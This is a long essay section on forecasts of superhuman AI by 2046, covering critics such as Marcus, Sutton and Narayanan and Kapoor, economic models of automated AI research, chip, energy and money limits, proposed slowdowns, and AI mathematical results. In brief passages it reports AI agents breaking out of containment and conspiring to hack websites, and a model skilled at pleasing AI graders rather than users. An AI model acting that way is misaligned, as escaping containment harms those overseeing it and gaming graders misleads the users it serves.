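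In the same article, published on 2 September, Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024 for Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Some are within reach of ordinary people, while others, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book, would take exceptional ability. Another is turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. By that autumn, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, Anthropic had a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is not the same as converting any written proof, but it is close enough that Marcus's count should be reconsidered.

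AI is less likely to meet the challenges that involve good writing. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines very seriously, still thinks AIs write remarkably badly. Invented facts also remain a problem, and they matter more in law or medicine than in mathematics, where a proof checker rejects a false step. The results of 2026 mostly don't address this part of Marcus's argument. A system can make hundreds of bad guesses on the way to a proof if a checker catches them all, but most work has no checker that reliable.

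### Sutton: learning from experience

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning. Marcus wants people to build in more structure, but Sutton thinks language models already depend too much on people. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they are a dead end. He said they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, have no goal whose success or failure can be checked against events, and do not learn from their ordinary work.

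Earlier that year Sutton and David Silver, another leading researcher in reinforcement learning, had predicted that AI would soon learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data. This has partly happened, since much of models' recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. But those models had all learned from human text first, which Sutton did not think was a good foundation. So far the combination has worked much better than "dead end" suggests.

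Current models lack the ability to learn on the job. Someone who joins a company is usually far more useful after six months than on the first day. A model can keep notes about its work, but its network normally stays the same until its developer trains a new version. Patel (2026) accepts this point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He has argued for a year and a half that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits how useful they are, and he thinks people are wrong to assume that a system like GPT-6 can do all office work.

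In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over three months after seeing how fast AI was improving in fields where a computer can check the answers. He thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that it would make so much progress in one year that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow soon afterwards.

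If he is right, an AI that can't learn on the job could still invent one that can. This depends on whether AI research is enough like mathematics. Some of it is, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error. But testing how well an AI learns over months takes that long to run, and agents are still weak at choosing which ideas to pursue. If learning on the job requires a new idea of the kind only people have had so far, Patel's date will be too early.

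Like LeCun, Sutton mostly disputes the route to human-level AI rather than the dates. In talks during the 2010s he gave a 25% chance that people would understand human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance that they would by 2040, and a 10% chance that they never would.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Their term "normal" covers technologies as significant as electricity and the internet.

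"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides a technology's history into four stages: somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they replaced the steam engine and left everything else in place. The large gains came around forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories. AI could likewise progress rapidly in the laboratory while the economy changed slowly.

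They also distinguish a system's ability from its power, meaning what it can get done in the world. A machine that designs an excellent drug can't approve it, manufacture it or persuade doctors to prescribe it unless people give it the means. They think society can keep control of AI by deciding how much power to give it, however well it scores on tests. They do not find "superintelligence" a useful category because people also use tools, so a fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them. A machine may far outperform an unaided person without outperforming a well-equipped team.

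The need for real-world testing may even limit how fast AI's abilities can grow. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes his argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix the failures. They have to wait for that data, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

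In their follow-ups, Kapoor and Narayanan accept more about what AI can do but keep their argument about society. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck.

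They also replied that month to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers called for extraordinary government action. They accepted that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks than restrict what AI companies release.

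Narayanan (2026) made his largest concession in *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July. He says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He hopes instead for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether such a break is coming, as people with short timelines think it is.

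Most of the economic evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Thompson agreed with them because American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. Hanania wrote in November, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, that those who predicted rapid progress in AI had clearly been right, which makes the lack of faster growth or job losses harder to explain. People still use AI for few tasks at work, though its use is spreading somewhat faster than forecasters expected. Most of the forecasters Todd compared expected people to use it for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

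Their critics mostly argue that this will not last. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that unreliable systems and slow adoption are real obstacles, but thinks the original essay understates how much AI will change. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes how the *AI 2027* scenario gets around slow adoption. In that scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones exempt from many ordinary rules, and profit and rivalry push both to use AI quickly. No government has to do this, but one that expected to lose a war or an industry by waiting would have a strong reason to.

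A simpler reply is that the claim requires superintelligent machines to exist and be connected by 2046, not to be widely used. One company could build and connect them in its own data centres while most offices carried on as before. Slow adoption would prevent this only if AI needed years of experience in the outside world to become superintelligent. Even if AI spread as slowly as electricity, which factories took 40 years to adopt, some of that adoption would happen by 2046, 24 years after ChatGPT appeared.

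### What would count against each position

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls sceptical colleagues saying twenty years ago that they would start to worry once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites or solved a Millennium Prize Problem. He thinks these things have now happened, and he is impatient with people who respond by promising to worry when AI passes a harder test.

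The best protection against this is to name the tests early. These would be reasonable ones:

| Position | Would count against it | Would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | One system outperforms the best specialists in nearly every field | Gains in one field keep costing ability in others |
| LeCun | A robot run by a language model learns unfamiliar housework with about as much practice as a person needs | Robots stay far behind for years while models master text and code |
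| Marcus | Models invent facts no more often than careful experts do, with nothing checking their answers | Larger models invent facts about as often as today's |
| Sutton | Systems that don't learn on the job outperform experienced staff in most professions | Progress stalls until someone builds models that keep learning |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Productivity grows at several times its usual rate within a few years of a breakthrough | AI far outscores people for a decade while productivity grows normally |

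Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Marcus's ten challenges run until the end of 2027, which is also when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

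## Whether research, computing power and electricity can sustain the pace

Forecasts of superhuman AI in 2028 and in 2060 often start from the same trends. They differ mainly because people with short timelines expect AI to take over AI research and speed those trends up, while people with long timelines expect new ideas to become harder to find, or companies to run short of chips, electricity, data or money. A model from economics makes this disagreement precise.

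### A model of self-improvement

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives growth in a whole economy. In the version for AI, A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs for a given result, and E is research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is

growth rate of A = c × E^a / A^b.

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, but a is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the pace a given effort can achieve.

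As long as people do the research, progress slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI does it, effort rises with software quality, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and, with a new constant k, the formula becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b).

Growth therefore speeds up only if a exceeds b. Suppose that a − b is 0.1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first doubling takes a time T, all the later ones together take a finite time:

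T × (1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …) = T / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15T.

If the first doubling took four and a half months, software quality would become infinite in under six years. Some physical limit would stop the process before that point, but progress could become extremely fast first.

If a − b is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. Progress never stops, but after ten doublings it is half as fast. Economists call this fizzling out. If the first doubling again takes four and a half months, the software's efficiency would still double about 23 times by 2046, compared with 53 times at a steady pace. That would make it several million times as efficient.

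Switching from human to AI researchers could also suddenly increase research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI agents could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. It divides the approximately 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 an AI agent uses on a task that takes a researcher one working day. The paper allows for the result being ten times too high or too low, and assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

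### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report the ratio r = a/b, which is above 1 when growth speeds up. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of published papers and compared it with how quickly each field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for language models, where it ran from 1.07 to 3.21. The widest of the three intervals ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

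Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because fields borrow from one another. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also warn that economists have tested the Jones model on inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research could multiply them a thousandfold.

Chan and colleagues averaged the values for the three fields to get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But an a of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to believe if they sometimes duplicate one another's work. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months instead of 17.

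The Jones model also assumes that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given number of chips produces on those tasks. The slower of the two to improve limits the pace of research, because greater efficiency doesn't speed up the tasks that still need people, and greater capability spreads the same chips over more tasks.

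The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion requires both to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result is near 50% mainly because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out the chips that companies need for training and experiments, so a chip shortage could prevent an explosion even if both returns exceed 1.

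In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback from better models to faster research is already strong enough to sustain itself. In recent years research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled annually, so each doubling of efficiency takes about a doubling of effort and adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, a gain of about 15% a point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity while its models rose by 16 points. That estimate is probably too high, and it still amounts to only 9% a point.

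By this calculation, AI was speeding up research in September 2026 but had not yet set off a self-sustaining acceleration. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic is compatible with that, since AI can make research faster without making it keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

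An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that stage became free, training would still cost half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI will very likely be better at some parts of the work than at others.

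### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers share a limited supply of chips, so a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers could not run a million times as many experiments.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing, which in a standard economic formula gives

research effort = labour^(1/3) × computing^(2/3).

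Eight times as much labour with the same chips then only doubles research effort. The estimates of r have to be divided by three, which puts them all between 0.4 and 0.63, well below the threshold.

That formula assumes that labour can partly make up for missing chips, but nobody knows how far. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour is a good substitute for computing, presumably because cleverer researchers can design fewer and better experiments. In the second, useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, so extra labour adds almost nothing without extra chips.

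AI progress might still accelerate greatly despite a shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a common formula in which labour and computing are only weak substitutes. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Another paper from the research group, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times as fast.

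Better research judgement might get more out of the same chips. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the fastest simulated takeoffs come from AI that keeps improving at choosing and interpreting experiments. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and superintelligence does not arrive until more chips are available. Lifland estimated a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding.

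How much software can improve without more computing depends heavily on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that many past gains in efficiency came from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale. Other gains may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the historical record overstates how much software can improve without more computing. But some earlier studies probably underestimated how fast software has improved overall, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, but no company has published such a test.

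In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, defined as a two-year period before 2029 with as much combined progress in computing and software as the six years from 2018. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outperform people at month-long research projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed.

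The lack of chips is a strong reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within a year or two, but a weaker reason to doubt superintelligence by 2046, because companies will get new chips over those twenty years.

### Chips, electricity, data and money

The amount of computing used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. Companies have made up the difference partly by running their chips for longer and by taking a larger share of the world's supply.

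AI companies cannot keep lengthening their training runs or increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training times have been growing by about 40% a year, but that runs of more than about nine months are not worth it. Companies should reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year and the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by about 2028.

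Supplies of memory chips and power equipment are already tight. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that buyers wait two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines, and that manufacturers are reluctant to build many new factories. Such waits could easily make a forecast for 2028 wrong, but over twenty years manufacturers would have time to build the factories.

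In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply.

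Those shortages are local. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency expects the world to use 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, and 1,000 would be only about 3% of that. If data centres kept doubling their use every five years, they would need 8,000 terawatt-hours by 2045. Power companies would have to add about 470 terawatt-hours a year for them, less than half of the 1,100 that the agency expects them to add each year for all uses until 2030. That would be expensive and unpopular but probably possible.

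Electricity could still slow the growth of computing. The agency expects AI data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, a rise of about 25% a year. Even if chips' performance per unit of electricity improved by 49% a year, as their performance per dollar has, total AI computing would grow only about 1.9-fold a year. Either chip sales will slow from their present 2.5-fold growth, or chips' energy efficiency will have to improve much faster, or the agency's projection is too low. The agency sees a possible upside after 2030, once investment has relieved the shortages.

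Written text may run short sooner. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage in mathematics and programming, and probably in much of AI research, but in biology feedback may take months of laboratory work.

Money is probably the firmest limit on the present rate of growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate it would be spending about $10 trillion a year by late 2030, roughly a third of the present American economy. The energy agency notes that technology companies can no longer fund their data centres themselves, so construction now depends on investors' confidence. Better AI brings in more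 revenue to pay for chips, but spending cannot outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the main trends can continue until 2030. The most likely causes of an earlier slowdown, it says, are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or shortages of chips and energy. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, expects growth in training compute to slow by a factor of three to four after 2027–2029. At that pace, repeating the growth of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

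### What slower growth would leave by 2046

A rough calculation shows how much slower growth could still achieve. Cunningham and colleagues find that multiplying training compute by 2.7 has gone with an increase of about 6.5 ECI points. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year from computing and software together. If the relationship holds, more computing alone would contribute the following over the next twenty years:

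| Growth of training compute | Total increase by 2046 | ECI points | Years of progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year until 2030, then 49% a year | about 370,000 times | 83 | 6 |
| 49% a year from now on | about 2,900 times | 52 | 4 |
| A doubling every three years | about 100 times | 30 | 2 |

If companies never again raise their budgets for a training run and rely entirely on chips getting cheaper, as in the second row, they would still gain more than twice the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Better software would increase the gains in all three rows, perhaps doubling them.

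A slowdown could therefore mean that the next twenty years bring only as much progress as perhaps four to twelve years at the recent pace. If superintelligence is three years away at that pace, it would probably still arrive well before 2046, but if it is thirty years away, it probably wouldn't arrive by then unless AI speeds up AI research.

### Deliberate limits

Companies and governments could also slow AI down on purpose. In a November 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law for the leading companies that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

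If a company takes six months to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait makes progress about a third slower, which would shift a forecast of 2028 to about 2029. The same rule would have a far larger effect in an intelligence explosion, because it would limit a company to about four generations a year however fast the AI researchers worked.

At the end of that month, The Next Web reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a potentially stricter measure, agreed ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability. Pachocki wants to define such ceilings partly by perplexity. If nobody showed that their safeguards were good enough to raise a ceiling, it could remain in place past 2046, and superintelligence would then not exist even if companies knew how to build it.

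Either plan works only if every serious developer follows it, and a company or country that cheated could gain a large lead. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to develop ways of checking compliance before they need them. Large data centres are easy to find, and the energy agency already tracks 93 of them by satellite. Software research inside an existing data centre is much harder to detect, so an agreement to limit new chips would be easier to enforce than one to limit automated research.

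An international agreement looks unlikely soon. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. But governments can change their minds quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite the Trump administration, which departed from its earlier hands-off approach in its reaction to Claude Mythos. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

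Most forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, leave out deliberate slowdowns. One reason is that researchers can extend a trend in computing or test scores but have no comparable trend for political decisions. Another is that governments need to know what will happen if they do nothing before they can decide whether to act. A forecast that assumed they would act might persuade them that they don't need to.

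Anyone using such a forecast to judge the claim about 2046 has to account for the chance of a deliberate halt. If the chance of superintelligence by 2046 is 50% without a halt, and there is a 20% chance of a halt that lasts until then, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. This assumes that a halt is equally likely whether or not superintelligence is near. Governments are probably more likely to impose one when it is near, which would bring the overall chance below 40%.

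## How far above people a machine can get, and at what

If nobody halts development, machines could surpass people in several ways, three of which Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person but thinks much better, as people think better than chimpanzees.

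Speed alone would be a large advantage. Bostrom estimated that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It would also get a higher IQ score, because parts of most IQ tests have time limits. During the 45 minutes that the WAIS-5 takes, it would have the equivalent of 7,500 hours to think, or nearly four working years. But it wouldn't know any more words, and someone who can't find the rule behind a pattern in half an hour may still not find it in four years.

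Adding more minds has a similar limit. A thousand ordinary people would probably include someone who could solve nearly any puzzle on the test, but they would have little chance with a puzzle that only one person in a billion can solve.

A machine could therefore outscore everyone alive on a timed test by working faster. But people who speak of an IQ *far* above human levels seem to mean a machine that solves problems people couldn't solve with any amount of time or help, which requires better thinking.

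### Fields where machines already lead

The best evidence of better thinking comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found a way to estimate how many primes there are below any number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for one million: there are 78,498 primes, and Gauss's method gives about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number *x* above 2,657 is less than

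√*x* × ln *x* / 8π,

which is about 550 for one million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of a function called zeta, whose important zeros (the points where it equals zero) should all lie on one line.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. By mid-November, after about six weeks of work, Claude and Levent Alpöge had a full proof. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right place to try them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, proposing dozens of steps that astonished him. He does not yet understand every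 argument in the proof, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

Nobody could check 17 million lines by hand, so computers did. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the ones before. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's public library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

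Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published solutions to two problems in optimization. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls them the field's two big open problems. Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best plan under constraints that are simple sums. An example is finding the cheapest animal feed that contains enough of every nutrient. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they were guaranteed to finish within grew with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI's models found a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, for which that guaranteed limit depends only on the number of variables and constraints and grows no faster than a fixed power of those numbers.

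The other problem is about the many-sided shape enclosed by the constraints of a linear program. If there is a best plan, one can be found at a corner of this shape. The simplex method, which many companies use, moves from corner to corner along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether *n* − *d* steps are always enough to get between any two corners of a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions. For a cube, 6 − 3 = 3 steps are enough. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs more, but only about 5% more. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* would always be enough. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that one would, and OpenAI's models proved it false.

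Mathematicians had tried hard to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, including in an open online project that Gil Kalai ran in 2010. He ran another in 2015 on the sunflower conjecture, an unrelated problem about families of sets. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports that OpenAI's November release resolved both. The Hirsch result will change little in practice, though. Huiberts notes that the smallest shape in the proof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and that working versions of the simplex method use tricks the conjecture ignores.

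In cryptography, Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which halves HAWK's effective key strength. Key strength is the power of two in the number of steps an attacker needs, so halving a strength of 128 would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The model also sped up the best attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by 200 to 800 times. Neither attack threatens any system in use.

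These results don't all show the same kind of superiority. Cryptographers might well have found the HAWK weakness with a few more years, so speed could explain that result. Speed explains the Riemann proof less well, because number theorists had 167 years to find one, and breadth may explain it better. Alpöge wrote that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had expected as a student. One model can draw on all of it at once, while a group of specialists would first have to explain their fields to one another. Some of the proof was also unnecessary, since a later version is more than 200 times shorter.

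### Why these fields came first

In all these fields, a computer or an expert can tell whether an answer is right. Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, and cryptographers can run an attack against a small version of a scheme and see whether it recovers the key. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With a reliable checker, 500 attempts give a

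1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

chance of a correct answer that everyone can recognise. Without a checker, the same 500 attempts produce about five right answers among 495 wrong ones, and somebody still has to choose.

A company can also generate millions of mathematical problems for a model to practice on, reward it for each correct solution and repeat the process overnight. It cannot train the model this way on company mergers or peace treaties, which are rare and take years to judge.

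Even in cryptography, a person had to insist on a hard target. Anthropic published some of its researchers' prompts, and Willison (2026) quotes them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. In one, a researcher wrote that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try. In others, researchers refused to let the model change its target and reminded it to look for something worth publishing.

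### Uneven ability

Choosing a worthwhile problem is part of research judgement, and models are much worse at it than at proofs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers first discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only strong preferences. On the 92 resulting pairs, the best model in August, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time.

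A score of 60% is about 55 pairs correct. Someone tossing a coin would get about 46, give or take five, so the result is only weak evidence that the model could judge proposals at all. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. A deeper problem with using the test to look for superhuman ability is that it measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points.

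*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this by using later events. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers published in those areas in 2026. The proposals covered similar tasks and methods to the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them rated those that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that the models had not found opportunities people had missed. The AI proposals were weakest on expected success.

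Judging what people want is another weak point. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user asked for. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user needs.

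Some failures involve much simpler tasks. GPT-5.5 has trouble with clocks, an example also given in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, and LeCun has complained about self-driving cars. Neither failure has stopped models from proving theorems. But a superintelligence can't be near chance at judging research, because that is an important mental task.

### Limits on any intelligence

Some problems would remain hard for a mind of any quality. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that the main purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and plan for it, and that much of the world is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. The paper's example is an object whose position *x* changes every second according to

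*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9.

If it starts at 0.5 metres, it moves to 0.25 − 1.9 = −1.65, then to about 0.82, and so on without ever repeating. Someone who mismeasures the starting point by one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, can predict the position for about 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends this only to 74 seconds.

The reason is that the error grows exponentially. An initial error ε becomes about ε*e*^(λt) after *t* seconds, where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast fails when the error reaches some size Δ, so it lasts for

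T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε).

In this example, each tenfold reduction in ε adds about four seconds to T. Even a measurement accurate to the Planck length, the smallest distance that has a clear meaning in physics, would extend the forecast to only about 154 seconds.

Weather is harder still, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. In a theory that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969, an error half as wide takes only about 0.63 times as long to double its width. Suppose the last doubling, to the size of a whole weather system, takes six days. The one before takes 3.8 days, the one before that 2.4, and all of them together take

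6 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 16 days.

A weather forecaster whose errors start at an eighth of their final size can predict about 12 days ahead. Perfect instruments would add only four days. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites two 2019 studies that put the real limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days.

The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast may not be exact. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, and got useful forecasts for more than 30 days. But they had to use the later weather to find the right adjustments, and GraphCast may understate how fast small errors grow.

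The 2020 paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be "minimally, if at all" more capable than people. This doesn't follow, because a planner can often succeed without predicting a chaotic system. A pilot, for example, can correct for gusts without having foreseen them. The paper itself points out that a small advantage can be decisive in competition, as when a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else dominates a market.

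Its second argument is that extra searching brings diminishing returns. The paper compared the moves that the chess program Stockfish chose in 100 positions with those from a four-hour search of 17 billion possible positions. Searching a billion positions did no better than searching eight million. This is a good reason to doubt that speed alone will take a machine very far, but it gives little reason to doubt that better thinking could. AlphaZero, which the paper also mentions, beat Stockfish while examining about a thousand times fewer positions per second, because it was better at judging which ones were worth examining.

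Missing information limits machines as much as it limits people. If two diseases cause identical symptoms and 70% of patients with those symptoms have the first, no doctor or machine can be right more than 70% of the time without another test. People often guess less accurately than the available information allows, so a machine can do better, but only up to that limit.

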